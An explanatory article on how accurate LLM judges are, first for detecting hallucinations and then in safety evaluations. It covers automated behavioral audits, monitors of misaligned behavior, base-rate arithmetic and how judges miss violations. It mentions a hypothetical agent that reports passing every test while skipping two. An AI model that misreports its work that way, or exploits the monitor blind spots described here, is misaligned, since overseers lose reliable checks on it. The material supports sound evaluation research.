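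At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and other models that reason at length, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%. The website CodingFleet calls this pattern a "reasoning tax" and concludes that more thinking makes models hallucinate more. That may be true, but a detector that penalizes paraphrase would produce the same pattern if reasoning models copy less from the articles. With 7,700 articles, sampling error is less than one percentage point, but testing more articles would not remove such a bias.

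Vectara's announcement doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity on the new articles, so readers can't correct the rates themselves. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of faithful summaries and catches 60% of hallucinated ones, Flash-Lite's true rate would be about 2%. If it instead catches only 17% of hallucinated summaries, as HHEM-2.1 did on FaithBench's much harder cases, the true rate would be about 9%.

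Tamber and colleagues compared the older leaderboard's ranking of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on human labels, counting unwanted, questionable and benign hallucinations. The two rankings put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. A random ranking would disagree with the human ranking on about 22 pairs on average, and roughly one random ranking in seven would agree with it at least as well as the leaderboard did. FaithJudge reduced the number of disagreements to 6, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

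The comparison puts the leaderboard at a disadvantage, because the human ranking is based only on FaithBench's 75 hard passages, not on all the leaderboard's articles. With so few summaries per model, some of the human ranking is also due to chance. FaithJudge had an advantage because it was given the annotators' work on other summaries of the same articles.

Even with FaithJudge, the hallucination rates depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and one another's responses, 511 from each model. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

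| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | o3-mini's responses | Llama 4 Maverick's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

The hallucination rate for o3-mini is 6% with Gemini as the judge and 18% with Llama. But the three judges rank the models in almost the same order, and none ranks itself first. These rankings show little sign of the "echo chamber" effect that Vectara has argued is a risk when a language model judges a similar one.

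Godbole and Jia advise anyone who claims that one model hallucinates less than another to have people check the detector's verdicts on both. To tell a 10% rate from a 12% rate with a two-point margin of error at 95% confidence, people would have to label about 1,900 summaries by each model. With prediction-powered inference and a judge as accurate as o3-mini with FaithJudge, they would still have to label at least about 1,300.

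## What do these findings imply for model judges in safety evaluation?

Safety evaluators use model judges to decide whether another model's output is harmful, dishonest or against its instructions. GPT-4o's 56% on FaithBench does not predict how well such a judge will do. In direct tests, safety judges have ranged from close agreement with people to little better than chance. The research on summaries is still useful because in both tasks, a judge's sensitivity and specificity determine how far its verdicts can be trusted. When violations are rare, most of a good judge's flags can be false alarms, and a judge with low sensitivity can easily miss every violation in a test.

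### What safety judges do

Anthropic has assessed every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a set of tools called Petri. One model, the auditor, simulates a situation and interacts with the model under test. A separate judge model then scores the transcript for behavior such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. The judge also picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to review.

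Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents published with its new models, report an audit that works in this way. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, scored on about 30 kinds of behavior. In 2026 the company described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on this audit and reported a "slight regression" for Claude Mythos 5.1. As with hallucination rates, readers can't tell what a small difference between two models means without the judge's error rates on each.

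### What carries over from summaries

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, treats summarization and safety as two uses of the same method. In both, a judge compares a text with a written definition and often answers yes or no, so researchers can measure its sensitivity and specificity in the same way.

People also disagree about borderline cases in both tasks. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labeled 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. After they discussed their differences, 108 were still ambiguous. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132, or 78%. Like FaithBench, this sample has an unusually high share of disputed cases, so GPT-4o would probably do better on ordinary responses.

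GPT-4o's main fault on FaithBench was missing hallucinations, and misses are usually worse than false alarms in a safety test. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a missed violation could lead a company to release a model with a serious fault. Some safety judges have the same tendency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, three judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a model built for Arabic) had more misses than false alarms with every prompt. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by at least 14 to 1 without worked examples and by about 5 to 1 with them. These ratios compare counts, so they also depend on how many of the responses were violations. But the lower ratio with examples is consistent with the results on summaries, where examples made GPT-4o stricter.

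Other safety judges, including a fourth judge in UDHRBench, mostly raise false alarms. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new judge will err in the same direction as GPT-4o did on FaithBench.

### What is different about safety

A judge of summaries is given the source, but a safety judge often has only the response and a definition of harm, so it must rely on its own knowledge to decide whether, for example, some financial advice is dangerous. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested judges in this situation. They were generally poor at finding problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Different judges also gave conflicting verdicts on the same response.

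Judges can do much better when they have a reference answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of models that answer from retrieved documents. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, received a summary of the unsafe answer the researchers expected and decided whether each response matched it. On 100 examples, the judge agreed with one annotator 96% of the time and with the other 95%, while the annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time. The two studies set different tasks, so the reference answer may not be the only reason for the better result.

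The lack of a source doesn't always make a safety judgment harder. A judge can recognize an explicit threat without comparing it with anything, whereas many of the errors in FaithBench are only a word or two long. Some questions about honesty do have a source. If an AI agent reports that its program passed every test, a judge can compare the report with the log, which may show that the agent skipped two tests. FaithBench is most relevant here because this is the same task as checking a summary. But its passages are all short and were picked for their difficulty, and an agent's log can be far longer.

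Safety evaluators also define violations in different ways. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people rate responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request) and counted everything from 3 up as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work, while another evaluator might count only instructions that do. A judge that follows one rule will seem to make many mistakes when scored by the other.

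A safety judge may also refuse to give a verdict, which is rarely a problem with news summaries. In UDHRBench, one judge's safety filter refused a disproportionate share of the responses that violated the benchmark's standards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge refuses to rate half of the harmful ones but rates all the others correctly. An evaluator who leaves out the refusals would find 50 harmful responses among 950, or 5.3%, instead of the true rate of 10%. RAG-Safety-Bench's judge returned no label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted all of these as "false," the label for responses that did not match the unsafe answer.

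Surface wording can affect judges in both hallucination detection and safety evaluation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that cues such as length and a confident tone changed judges' verdicts on summaries even when the content was the same. A safety judge with this weakness might rate responses partly on how they sound.

### Does reasoning help a safety judge?

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran each judge with and without written reasoning on nine safety tests and, for hallucination detection, six sets of answers based on documents, one of them from RAGTruth. Reasoning usually made the judges more accurate overall, but it often made them catch fewer violations when the researchers allowed very few false alarms.

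To measure this, Chegini and colleagues recorded the probability that a judge assigned to the verdict "unsafe." They raised the threshold for a flag until the judge wrongly flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, and counted how many unsafe texts it still flagged. The table gives averages over the nine safety tests.

| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms, without reasoning | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms, with reasoning |
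|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |

With reasoning, the fine-tuned judge caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts at its normal threshold but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, its sensitivity was 13.8%, about a third of what it achieved without reasoning. This was the largest drop among the judges. At that limit, reasoning lowered sensitivity by only about two points for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning and for Qwen2.5-14B, and it made the Llama model slightly less accurate overall.

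The cause seems to be overconfidence. The fine-tuned judge gave many doubtful texts a middling score when it didn't reason, but with reasoning, nearly all of its scores were close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In an example from the ordinary Llama model, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A threshold high enough to exclude mistakes like this also excludes many real violations.

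Hallucination detectors showed a similar pattern. With reasoning, one fine-tuned detector caught 75.6% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth but also flagged 12.2% of the faithful answers. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught only 6.9% of the hallucinations. CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, was an exception. Reasoning raised the share of its hallucinations that the model QwQ-32B caught at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model made few false alarms with reasoning even without the limit. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning raised the share to 79.2%.

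Asking a judge to state its confidence as a number worked poorly on the safety tests, as it did for GPT-6 Sol with hallucinations. QwQ-32B without reasoning caught 30.6% of the unsafe texts at the 1% limit when the researchers used its internal probabilities, but only 10.0% when they used its stated confidence.

Whether this matters depends on how many false alarms an evaluator can tolerate. A message filter that blocked 15% of users' harmless messages would be unacceptable, but a safety team may be willing to review that share of harmless transcripts. When Chegini and colleagues allowed a 15% false-alarm rate, reasoning changed the sensitivity of the four ordinary models in the table by about one point or less. The study also used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, all older than today's best models, so evaluators should repeat the comparison with the judge they plan to use.

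### Why do studies of safety judges disagree?

The most favorable broad study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general models with up to five prompts each. The models had to recognize harmful advice, illegal activity, personal information and other problems in 534 items. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. About half of the items were violations, so if its two error rates were equal, GPT-4o missed about 4% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 4% of the other items. Over five repeats of the test, GPT-4o and the other 11 best models each gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time.

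*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared four fine-tuned safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from tests that try to provoke harmful output. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

| | Favorable study | *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 37 general models, plus five specialized ones | Four fine-tuned safety judges |
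| Items | 534, covering eight tasks | 6,642, all from tests meant to provoke harmful output |
| Selection | About half violations, half acceptable | Only responses that another judge had flagged |
| Labels | One annotator | The researchers and hired labelers |
| Result | F1 of 0.96 for GPT-4o | Accuracy slightly above 50% on average |

The selection of items explains part of the difference. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, first screened all the responses, and people labeled only those it flagged. This excluded most ordinary refusals, which almost any judge would classify as harmless. The harmless responses that remained were all ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. FaithBench's selection had a similar effect, so neither result shows how well a judge would do on ordinary outputs.

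The labels do show that only 22% of StrongREJECT's own flags were correct. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful and the other 5,205 (78%) as harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) An evaluator who reported every flag as a safety failure would have counted more than four times as many failures as the human raters did.

The type of judge matters too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test GPT-4o or any other general model as a judge. In the favorable study, the specialized judges also did worse on average than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size, and the two ShieldGemma models performed close to chance. Both studies suggest that judges fine-tuned for one definition of harm may fail when the definition or the kind of text changes.

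The favorable study has its own weaknesses. One person wrote all the labels, and only 34 items came from attempts to get around a model's safety training, the situation that *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines. Every conversation was in English and consisted of one question and one answer. The researchers also had to drop the OpenAI reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked many of the inputs.

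*Chain of Risk* (2026) provides more support for model judges. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three people rated the severity of harm in 80 examples from 1 to 5. For final responses, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.82, compared with 0.78 between two people. Eighty examples are too few to establish that the judges were better than the people. The researchers also balanced the sample, so the results don't show how well the judges perform when violations are rare.

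### When violations are rare

Suppose that 1% of a model's 10,000 outputs are bad, and that a judge misses 5.9% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 28.8% of good ones, as GPT-6 Sol did with hallucinations in RAGTruth:

bad outputs flagged: 100 × 0.941 ≈ 94

good outputs flagged: 9,900 × 0.288 ≈ 2,851

share of flags that are correct: 94 ÷ (94 + 2,851) ≈ 3%

The judge is still useful as a first filter. People would read the 2,945 outputs it flags instead of all 10,000, and would find 94 of the 100 bad ones, compared with about 29 if they read 2,945 at random. But the number of flags would greatly overstate how often the model misbehaves, since only 100 outputs are bad.

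The next table applies other judges' error rates to the same 10,000 outputs. The rates come from different tasks, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not rank the judges. For GPT-4o in the favorable study, both error rates are assumed to be 4%.

| Source of the error rates | Bad outputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, RAGTruth | 94 | 2,851 | 3% |
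| GPT-4o, FaithBench, simple prompt | 16 | 358 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, favorable safety study | 96 | 396 | 20% |
| Fine-tuned Llama safety judge, with reasoning, 1% false alarms | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned Llama safety judge, without reasoning, 1% false alarms | 40 | 99 | 29% |

On FaithBench, 90% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, because two thirds of the summaries were hallucinated. If only 1% of outputs were bad and its error rates stayed the same, 4% of its flags would be correct. Even a judge with the excellent results from the favorable study would then raise four false alarms for every correct flag.

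*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether an assistant's memory of earlier conversations had led it to give an unsafe response, and a person checked 855 cases. The judge caught all 81 real violations but also flagged 80 harmless cases. Those were only 10% of the harmless cases, but they made up half of its flags. If 1% of cases had been violations instead of 9.5%, only about 9% of its flags would have been correct with the same error rates. The paper sensibly treats the judge's violation rate as an upper limit.

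False alarms also build up when a test makes many attempts and fails the model if the judge flags any of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 100 independent attempts, a perfectly safe model would fail 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the testing method that seemed to provoke the most harmful responses came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses before concluding that a model has failed.

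A judge makes more errors as it checks more outputs. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside users have it use tools. If a monitor checked a million sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. A company can reduce that number by having a second judge or a person check each flag, but those checks won't catch violations that the monitor missed.

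### What a clean result means

Suppose that people have reviewed every flag in a safety test and found no real violations. The model may be safe, or the judge may have missed the violations. If a judge has a sensitivity of *s* and makes independent mistakes, the chance that it misses all *k* violations is:

(1 − *s*)ᵏ

A judge with the 16% sensitivity that GPT-4o had on FaithBench would miss all five violations in a test 42% of the time (0.84⁵). The test would need 18 violations for the judge to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

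Safety judges can also be this weak. The fine-tuned Llama judge, limited to a 1% false alarm rate, would miss all five violations 48% of the time with reasoning and 8% of the time without it. A judge that caught 94% of violations would miss all five less than once in a million tries.

Real mistakes are seldom independent, though. If all five violations are of a kind the judge does not recognize, it will probably miss them all. If a judge with 16% sensitivity always either caught all five or missed all five, it would miss them all 84% of the time. More examples of the same kind would not help much, but more varied ones might.

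A test that finds no violations can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If a judge finds none in *n* random outputs, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*) with 95% confidence, where *s* is the share of violations the judge catches. For 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.3% with a perfect judge and 1.9% with a judge that catches 16% of violations, which is more than six times as high. The second result would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

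### What a safety evaluation should report

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge." More recently, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommended in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels on a representative sample, checking the judge for bias and keeping a log of its verdicts. But the document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave and tests of whether their safeguards can be broken, the two kinds that matter most here.

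When violations are rare, a representative sample contains too few of them to measure a judge's sensitivity well. At a 1% violation rate, 500 random outputs would contain about five violations. Even if the judge caught all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 55%. Evaluators therefore also need a set of known violations, including subtle ones and ones on which judges disagree. They should report sensitivity on this set separately, because hard cases make a judge look worse than it would on ordinary outputs.

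Safety evaluations that use model judges should give the counts behind each error rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% for its judge, which missed 26 violations in a sample of 270 responses. This rate divides the misses by all the responses, including the harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the responses were violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, but the 10 false alarms came from only about 75 harmless responses, which makes that rate about 13% as well.

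Similar totals don't show that a model judge and human raters agree on individual responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o labeled 150 of 300 responses unsafe and human raters labeled 136 unsafe. The paper describes the two as closely consistent, but they could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 responses.

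People should check some of the outputs that the judge passed. A review of flagged transcripts, like the one built into Petri, can expose false alarms but not violations that the judge scored as harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation, because its labelers saw only flagged responses. The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of passed outputs, but the sample needs to be large. If people read 300 and find no violations, up to about 1% of the passed outputs could still be violations.

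A safety evaluation report should name the exact version of the model judge and include its prompt, since changing either can change the results. It should also give the number of refusals and the threshold for flagging. Evaluators who try several judge prompts should choose one using some of the labeled examples and report its error rates on the others, or the error rates will look lower than they are. They should also explain how they found the test cases. Anthropic warns that its estimates of how often a behavior occurs come from a search designed to find failures, so they don't show how common the behavior is in normal use.

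For example, suppose an evaluator tests a model on 10,000 outputs and reports these results:

- The judge caught 90 of 100 known violations, so its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%.
- It wrongly flagged 10 of 500 harmless outputs, or 2%.
- It flagged 236 of the 10,000 outputs, and people confirmed 36 of these as violations.
- People read 300 of the outputs that it passed and found no violations.

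Dividing 36 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 40 violations, or 0.4% of the outputs. This assumes the real violations are about as hard to spot as the known ones. The 300 checks support the estimate only weakly, because they would turn up no violations about a fifth of the time even if the judge had missed 50 instead of 4. To rule out 50 misses with 95% confidence, people would have to read nearly 600 passed outputs and find no violations.
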